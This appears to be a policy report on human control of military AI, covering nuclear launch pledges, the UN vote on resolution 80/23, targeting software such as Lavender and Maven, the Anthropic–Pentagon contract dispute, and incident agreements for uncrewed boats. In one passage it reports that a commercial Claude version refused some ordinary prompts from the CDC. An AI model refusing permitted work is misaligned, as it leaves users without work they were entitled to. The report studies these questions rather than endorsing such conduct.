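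Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Their agreement covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to automate everything before it. It was still important because China had not previously made this commitment jointly with the United States. Russia has apparently made no comparable public pledge.

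The American statute is the only national law in the table. It states that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and one of the safeguards it lists is the principle of positive human action. "Positive" means that someone must do something for a launch to go ahead, so a system that fires unless a person stops it would violate the principle. But Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty, and the law does not bind any other country. In 2023 a group of legislators had proposed a stricter bill that would have denied funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

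The most recent commitment is also the vaguest. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

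Bessent's account is broader than the Biden understanding because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, though he did not mention nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because he spoke of a human being "involved", where Biden and Xi had affirmed human "control". He also moved between "any" decision and "major" operations without saying what makes an operation major. A nuclear strike would surely count, but a drone attack on a single vehicle probably would not.

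China's own account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore disagree about what their presidents promised, with no text to settle the matter.

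The fully automatic Dead Hand is a useful test of these commitments. A leader who switched it on in a crisis could claim to have decided then to use nuclear weapons if an attack followed, and therefore to have been "involved". This is a strained reading of the Biden understanding, but the wording does not clearly rule it out. The American principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decision is harder to evade, because no person would act at the moment of launch.

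### Why nuclear states did not support resolution 80/23

The General Assembly took up the subject for the first time in 2025. Mexico led the work on a draft resolution and presented it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The draft asked for very little in practical terms. Mexico's delegate told the First Committee that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

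The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

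The vote looks inconsistent, because the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) approvingly quotes some of the same governments. It cites the American and Chinese affirmation of 2024 and the French and British policy on actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions. (It does not mention that the United States had joined France and Britain in stating this policy in 2022.)

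Mennesson and Harjani summarise the nuclear states' reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and disclose information about them.

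The complaint about benefits has some merit. The preamble discusses malfunction, intrusion and misleading outputs at length, while the benefits it mentions concern disarmament and its verification. Some states without nuclear weapons shared the complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland also thought the sponsors had confused general digital risks with risks specific to AI.

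But this is a weak reason for a government to vote against a text whose main demand it already claims to meet. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition seeking agreement, and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back".

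Another explanation is the wording. Biden and Xi had promised human control over the launch decision, but the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems. Those could include the warning software that armed forces are now improving with AI. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines that put human control into practice, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they do so. That would commit them to explaining their procedures, which the earlier pledges had not. This explanation fits China well but fits France and Britain less well, because their own policy already covers the steps that inform a decision.

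The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026, but that does not oblige anyone to adopt a new text. In June 2026 governments also discussed military AI in Geneva, at a meeting the Assembly had requested in a separate resolution, 80/58. Many participants insisted that people must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Participants considered measures for military AI as a whole, ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge.

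The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more natural forum because its members include the five nuclear states that have made or discussed most of these pledges. But its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president blamed several disputes, above all one over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at all.

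### Checking a promise without inspections

No outsider can check whether a nuclear state is keeping these promises. New START inspectors could count warheads without uncovering them because the number was all they needed. An inspector of nuclear command would need to know how a launch order travels, how crews recognise a genuine one and what would happen if the leaders were dead. An enemy who learned this could try to block an order or forge one. Revealing details of the warning software would be almost as dangerous, because they could show which launches it is likely to miss.

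A program that can launch nuclear weapons would also leave very little physical evidence. It might run for decades without doing anything that an outsider could see, whereas a drone that attacks by itself may leave wreckage, and even a secret chemical arsenal includes bombs and cylinders. According to ORF, governments without nuclear weapons argue that uncertainty about how far rivals have brought AI into these systems makes each side less secure.

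Verification may matter less for nuclear command than for autonomous drones. An army might win battles by secretly letting its drones attack without an operator, but a leader who secretly lets a computer launch nuclear weapons gains much less and risks starting a nuclear war by accident. Most governments therefore have reason to leave the launch decision to people even if their rivals do not.

The exception is again the state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. Other governments cannot assume that such a state would tell them if it built an automatic system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though an automatic system can deter only an enemy who knows about it. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

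Declarations can still be useful if they are specific. A rival learns almost nothing from "Humans will remain in control." A government could instead state that no launch order can go out unless a named office acts, that it will not treat an attack as confirmed until two different kinds of sensor have detected it, or that it has no system that fires when communications fail. Any of these could be a lie, but officials who have publicly made a precise statement find it harder to approve a project that contradicts it, and legislators at home can ask about it.

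Exchanges of doctrine could show where governments mean different things by the same words. American officials might think that "human control" requires an officer to check the warning, and Chinese officials that it requires only a leader to give the order. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. Adding an entry on human control would be a modest next step, and would make it hard for Russia to object that the nuclear states had not discussed the matter among themselves.

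Exercises could test whether human control works in practice. A state could feed a false attack into a simulator, have the software report it with high confidence, and count how many crews reject it. Two governments could run the same test with their own officers on an invented warning system and compare the results without revealing anything about their real systems. They would find out how often trained officers with a few minutes to decide overrule a false warning, but they would learn nothing about hidden launch programs.

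## Targeting software and the companies that supply it

Decision-support systems are programs that propose targets or courses of action and leave the decision to a person. Armies use them to find people, vehicles and buildings to attack, and an officer approves each strike. Since the software can't attack anything by itself, it falls outside the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon. It also fits the premise that military AI is an enabling technology better than any other military use of AI does. The air force uses the bombs and aircraft it already had, and the program that sorts the intelligence may work much like a bank's fraud-detection software.

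Humanitarian law applies to these strikes as to any others, but no treaty deals with the software. The Harvard Belfer Center white paper *Code, Command, and Conflict* calls the legal guardrails for decision support "a work in progress" and notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes technology intended only for military use.

### From raw data to a target list

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers hidden among farms. Drones film the roads, satellites photograph the fields, and listening posts record radio and phone traffic. The software first matches these records by time and place, a step called data fusion, so that a lorry in a video, a warm engine in a satellite image and a phone signal from the same barn become one entry on a map. Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, in a similar way to combine commercial satellite images with classified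 intelligence. According to the Belfer Center, this helped Ukrainian forces strike precisely during the liberation of Kherson.

Next, the software estimates what each entry is. Image-recognition models label the lorry, and another model scores how closely its shape, route and contacts resemble those of known launchers. The software lists entries that score above a chosen threshold and ranks them by importance or by how soon they might move. It may add coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. An analyst checks the entry, a lawyer may advise, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

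Whoever sets the threshold largely decides how long the list will be and how many mistakes it will contain. For example, an armed group might have 30,000 members in a population of a million adults. A program that flags 90 percent of the members and only 2 percent of everyone else would list 27,000 members and 19,400 other people, so about two names in five would be wrong. A stricter threshold would remove many of the wrong names and some of the right ones. A commander who wants more targets can get them by loosening the threshold, without any new intelligence.

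Language models are a more recent addition to targeting software. They can read thousands of reports, answer an officer's questions about a site and draft the file that the commander sees. They may also make mistakes harder to catch. A reviewer can see in a video that a supposed launcher is a water tanker, but has to check the original report to find a false sentence in a fluent summary.

The same technology could protect civilians. The Belfer Center describes systems that pause an attack when they detect people passing through the area or symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

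### Gaza and Iran

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza is the best-documented case, though much of the detail comes from anonymous officers. The two best-known systems are Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

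In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reportedly mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

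If the officers' figures are right, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong, although the army did not strike everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, which a hundred officers could have managed in under five weeks. A shortage of staff therefore doesn't explain the 20-second checks very well.

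The United States reportedly used a language model in its war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. Press reports put the number of targets in the first 24 hours at about 1,000. They linked the campaign to the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, and to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The reports relied partly on unnamed officials, and they leave unclear how many of the targets the software suggested.

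A day has 86,400 seconds, so at a rate of 1,000 targets a day, a single officer approving them all would have 86 seconds for each. Three lawyers sharing the work around the clock would have a little over four minutes per target, and twenty analysts would have 29 minutes. The stage with the fewest people has the least time per target, so a commander might have less than a minute and a half to decide on a target that an analyst had studied for half an hour.

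Even these figures may be misleading, because planners probably chose many of the fixed targets, such as bases and bunkers, long before the war, and officers could have reviewed them for weeks. The calculation is more informative about mobile launchers and other targets that forces found after the fighting began, but the Pentagon has not published a separate count of those.

### What a rule could require

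Governments could regulate decision support by setting conditions on how staff turn a proposed target into an approved one.

They could start with a minimum level of human review. A fixed time, such as ten minutes per target, is simple to write down, but because of automation bias, an officer may spend that time and still accept the system's output uncritically. A better rule would require the reviewer to open at least one piece of raw evidence, such as the original video, and give a reason for the decision. Commanders would object that a launcher may fire and drive away during the review. That is a good reason to exempt targets that are about to attack, but not fixed targets such as bridges. The governments that got a clause on human review of AI-identified targets removed from the Geneva text are unlikely to accept one here.

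Record-keeping would be less of a burden. The software could log each proposal, its score, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time taken and the decision. Investigators could then see whether an officer had rejected any of the last 300 proposals. The log would sit on a server at headquarters, so it would survive the strike, and the army could seal it with a hash, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. Officers might fear prosecution, but that is a reason to keep the logs. Armies would also object that logs reveal intelligence sources. Waiting a year before showing the logs to anyone would partly meet that objection.

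Error testing would show a commander how reliable a score is. The army would run the system on cases with known answers, and repeat the test whenever it changed the threshold or moved to another region. But the truth is hard to establish in wartime. If analysts count every man killed in a strike as a militant, the measured error rate will be misleadingly low. Armed forces can also fairly object that human analysts make mistakes too, and that nobody publishes the analysts' error rates. An army could test both on the same cases, in secret if necessary, to find out which is more accurate.

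Another option is to limit what the software may look for, so that it could propose tanks, launchers and radars but not people. A program can recognise a tank by its shape, but it has to infer membership of an armed group from contacts and movements, and a militant's cousin or landlord may have similar ones. This rule would have excluded Lavender as the officers described it. Armies whose opponents wear no uniforms would object most strongly. Their analysts would go on compiling lists of people by hand, perhaps with more mistakes.

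Other states could not tell from a strike whether the army had followed any of these rules. For now, limits on targeting software have to come from the ministries that use it or the companies that supply it.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Companies have tried to set such limits before. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after employees protested, and Palantir later took over the project. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models but have since lifted the bans. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a return of the Maven tensions.

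The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the dispute and quotes both sides' emails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms allowed them to use it to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while both restrictions were in force.

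Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions on Claude's use. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The company was in much the same position as a state that signs an arms control treaty that provides for no inspections.

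The restrictions apparently did not cover target lists either, since a strike that a person approves is not autonomous. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in one military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing surveillance law was not written to address what AI made possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

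The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He objected that the military could not run a missile defence that way. However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

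On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

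The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it affected customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Negotiations had still not ended on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

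### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had invoked two procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier, so even a complete victory in court would not have given Anthropic a right to keep both its restrictions and the Pentagon as a customer.

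Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. His argument is somewhat persuasive for a model that is hard to replace, but less so when the supplier cannot interfere. The Pentagon can also always refuse the terms before it signs.

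The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas held in the majority opinion that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

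The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different risks. Lin stressed that Anthropic could do nothing to a model it had already delivered. Katsas was worried about design before delivery, when a developer can train a model to refuse some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would probably notice such refusals.

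On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Unless the ruling is overturned, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

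### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and published an extract. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run its own technical safeguards, and it later added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" a few days earlier.

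OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to what the Pentagon already had to do, because it allows a weapon to attack without human control whenever Pentagon policy does. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when the two sides signed it, so a later revision would not loosen the limit. Neither side has released the full contract, which is the only way to confirm this.

The legal position of suppliers changed again on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower. Its stated aim is to ensure that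 no company has the "capability" to block, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the forces depend on. Anthropic's restrictions gave it no such capability, because they were only written terms. A technical safeguard that lets OpenAI's models refuse a request is arguably closer to what the memorandum forbids.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

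These reviews mostly do not cover targeting software either. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software has found, identified and ranked them. Semi-autonomous weapons generally do not need senior officials' approval.

Trump's June memorandum gives only general instructions for updating the directive, and most of them apply to all national security uses of AI.

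| Subject | Directive as revised in 2023 | Instructions in the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | AI systems that respect the chain of command; commanders remain accountable |
| Approval | Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice | Remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" |
| Testing | Realistic tests before use | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due within 120 days |
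| Later changes | First major revision came after ten years | Review every year |

The memorandum calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not mention human judgement over the use of force. An operator with that ability could still learn of a target only after the weapon had attacked it. The Pentagon could keep the 2023 wording and satisfy the memorandum, or it could replace judgement before an attack with monitoring during one. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a limited update and notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

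The update was due on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

### How easily each limit is undone

A contract can set detailed limits that the CCW's 128 members would never agree on. A supplier can forbid one use of one product from the day both sides sign. It could also set conditions for target lists, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have done so. But the customer can switch to another supplier. By the Pentagon's own account in Fortune (2026), it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June 2026. A supplier's limit will probably last only if its model is hard to replace or its competitors insist on the same terms.

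A directive applies to every supplier at once. It is probably the best place for rules on review and records, because Pentagon officials can read classified code, order tests and stop a programme, which no foreign inspector could do. But a directive is also easy to undo. One sentence in the June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its "associated guidance". The guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Congress's December 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is still law, because a president cannot repeal a statute.

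Leaving a treaty takes longer than ending a contract or changing a directive. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members. A treaty also restrains the enemy, which neither of those can do. This matters to a commander whose officers must spend half an hour on each target while the other side spends 20 seconds.

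## Rules on how forces behave: incident agreements and declarations

Conduct rules limit behavior that a government's own sailors and pilots can see, such as how close a ship comes, what it signals and where it points its weapons. A government can therefore use them to restrain another state's forces without knowing what software those forces run. The rules apply in the same way to a crewed boat, a remotely controlled boat and a boat that steers itself.

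### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The usual model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. For years, their warships and aircraft had followed each other at close range and practised attacks. On two successive days in May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier after flying low past it.

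The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. After that the navies needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the negotiators, who were naval staff discussing practical matters with little political attention. They agreed on these main rules:

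- Ships avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and do not manoeuvre in heavy traffic.
- Ships on surveillance keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and do not shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots do not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects near them.
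- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement sets no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans preferred to rely on captains' judgement, which suits people who share a professional sense of what is dangerous. A navy that deploys an uncrewed boat has to define "a safe distance" as a number anyway, because the software needs one, so rules for such boats could be more exact than the agreement.

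Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents, and between meetings they passed complaints through the naval attachés in Moscow and Washington. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped.

Incidents seem to have become less frequent. American officials spoke of more than 100 a year in the late 1960s, while Navy Secretary John Lehman counted about 40 potentially serious ones in the year to June 1983. Better relations between the superpowers can't explain the lower figure, because 1983 was one of the tensest years of the Cold War. But both numbers come from the American side, which also decided what counted as serious, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the agreement.

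The agreement also had gaps. It applied on the high seas, but in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed as its territorial waters. The agreement's rules for encounters did not settle whether the American ships were allowed to be there.

Other governments copied the approach. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a broader treaty in 1989, the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). Among other things, it restricts using lasers in ways that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment, but doesn't limit the lasers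 themselves.

The approach has worked less well between the United States and China. They set up naval consultations in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. The Soviet navy mostly accepted that American ships could sail near its own on the high seas, but China objects to American military surveillance off its coast. A close pass may therefore be a deliberate attempt to drive an aircraft away that better signalling wouldn't prevent.

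### Proposals for uncrewed forces

Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted these ideas to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They call these confidence-building measures, meaning steps states take to prevent a war that neither side wants.

Their main worry is a crisis in which the two sides' forces are already close together. A government can tell a human captain, in effect, to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and expect the captain to interpret this sensibly. An autonomous boat follows its programming even if events have made that programming unwise, and without a radio link nobody can recall it. Today's language models can interpret such an instruction much better than the software of 2021 could. But the other side would still not know whether a sudden turn towards its ship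 was ordered, chosen by the software or caused by a fault.

The central proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near other forces, especially at sea and in the air. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre stress that outsiders can see how a vehicle behaves even though they can't see its code.

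One proposal is to prefer rules that states have their own reasons to keep. A government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon, and if every government did the same, none of the ships would start a fight. This depends on software that can tell an attack from a warning shot or an accidental collision. If two ships both mistook one of these for an attack, they could start a battle while following the rule.

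Another proposal is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Horowitz and Scharre admit that this is difficult. A navy might lie about a boat's mode, "levels of autonomy" are hard to define, and a marking that the other side trusts but misunderstands could be worse than none. Marking is probably the weakest of their ideas, because other states can't check whether a system is operating in the mode its marking declares.

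States could also bar autonomous systems from some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that two countries claim. A patrol boat in a closed area is easy to detect, but someone would still have to establish that it was autonomous. A ban on all uncrewed vehicles would avoid that problem. The places that most need such a rule are the hardest to agree on, because a government may think that withdrawing its boats would weaken its claim to the waters.

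The proposals on testing aim to prevent accidents, which become more likely if governments that fear falling behind field systems they have barely tested. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that armed forces publish how they test AI without publishing the results for particular weapons, as the United States already does for legal reviews of weapons. States could also adopt common test standards and let civilian scientists work together on AI safety. But a rival that learns to test properly will also build weapons that work better.

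Some evidence suggests that conduct rules can survive a violent clash. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought along their disputed Himalayan border in 2020, and at least 20 Indians died in one night. But both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths.

### Two uncrewed boats near a disputed reef

Suppose two states claim the same reef, and each patrols it with an armed uncrewed boat. One boat heads for the other at 20 knots to identify it, and the second turns to meet it at the same speed. They are closing at 40 knots, so they will collide in three minutes if they are two nautical miles apart. At 500 metres they have about 24 seconds, which is too little for most operators to understand the situation and intervene.

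An incidents agreement for such boats might contain the following rules. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Rule | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Each state announces its patrol area three days ahead | Radar or satellite images show the boat elsewhere |
| Each boat broadcasts its owner and a radio channel | Receivers nearby pick up no broadcast |
| Within two nautical miles, a person answers calls on that channel within a minute | The caller has a recording of the unanswered call |
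| Neither boat goes closer than 500 metres | Both boats' radars record the distance |
| Neither boat aims a weapon or targeting radar at the other | Cameras and radar receivers record it |
| A boat that loses its link turns away and slows down | The boat keeps coming after it stops answering |

The last rule deals with jamming, a serious problem for schemes that require a person to approve each attack. Under this rule, the boat may act by itself when it loses contact, but only to move away.

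If one boat passes the other at 80 metres, its owner could claim that the other boat caused the near miss, but the two boats' radar tracks would show which one turned and when. A forged track would have to match the other boat's track and any from a coastal radar or a passing ship. Jamming satellite navigation would not affect the recorded distance between the boats, because each radar measures it directly. Jamming might, however, cause an honest dispute about whether a boat was inside its announced area. The navies could seal their records with hashes, as Gubrud and Altmann propose for records of attacks.

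Investigators could identify the owner from the broadcast, the announced patrol or the port the boat returned to. They would not need to find out whether an operator, a program or a software fault had caused the turn, because the owner is responsible for the violation in every case. This avoids most of the problems of proving that a weapon is autonomous. An annual review might work better for software than for crews, since a navy that corrects dangerous behavior in one boat's software can correct it across the whole fleet.

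A state could still send an unmarked boat and deny owning it. It might also seize the other side's uncrewed boat, which is less provocative than capturing a crew. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. An agreement would need a rule against such seizures, as well as a statement that announcing a patrol does not affect anyone's territorial claim. Even then, it would apply only in peacetime and would not limit what the two states' boats could attack once they were at war.

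### Declarations on responsible use

Governments have found it easier to sign broad declarations on military AI than rules for particular encounters. The United States wrote one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The others came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of the declarations is legally binding.

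| Document | Main commitments | Endorsements | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible use in line with international law; further discussion | More than 50 | Both endorsed it |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, testing, and the ability to switch systems off | 58 by late 2024 | United States only |
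| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Human responsibility, safeguards, and human control of nuclear weapons decisions | More than 60 | United States only |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human oversight, clear command chains, risk assessment and training | 35 at the close, later 45 | Neither |

Support fell sharply at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, where only 35 of the 85 states taking part endorsed the document (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). A later list of endorsers has 45 names, including Britain, France and Pakistan (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026, *A Coruña Declaration*). Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

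The wording was probably not the main obstacle to US support. When the United States opposed the 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command, it complained that the text ignored AI's benefits. REAIM (2026) put those benefits first at A Coruña, including less danger to troops and better protection of civilians, but the United States still did not sign.

There is little evidence that any of these declarations changed what armed forces do, and it is hard to name a weapon that a government altered or cancelled because of one. States that endorsed the American declaration met in March 2024 and set up working groups, but they have no equivalent of the yearly meetings at which the American and Soviet navies reviewed each other's breaches. Many of the commitments also repeat what the endorsers already had to do. For instance, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons,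 and the United States, which is not a party to it, already carried them out.

The third summit was supposed to correct this by turning agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", an aim quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a fourth summit is doubtful, and any new one should do more than produce another document.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

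The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue with each other on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that their armed forces would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications.

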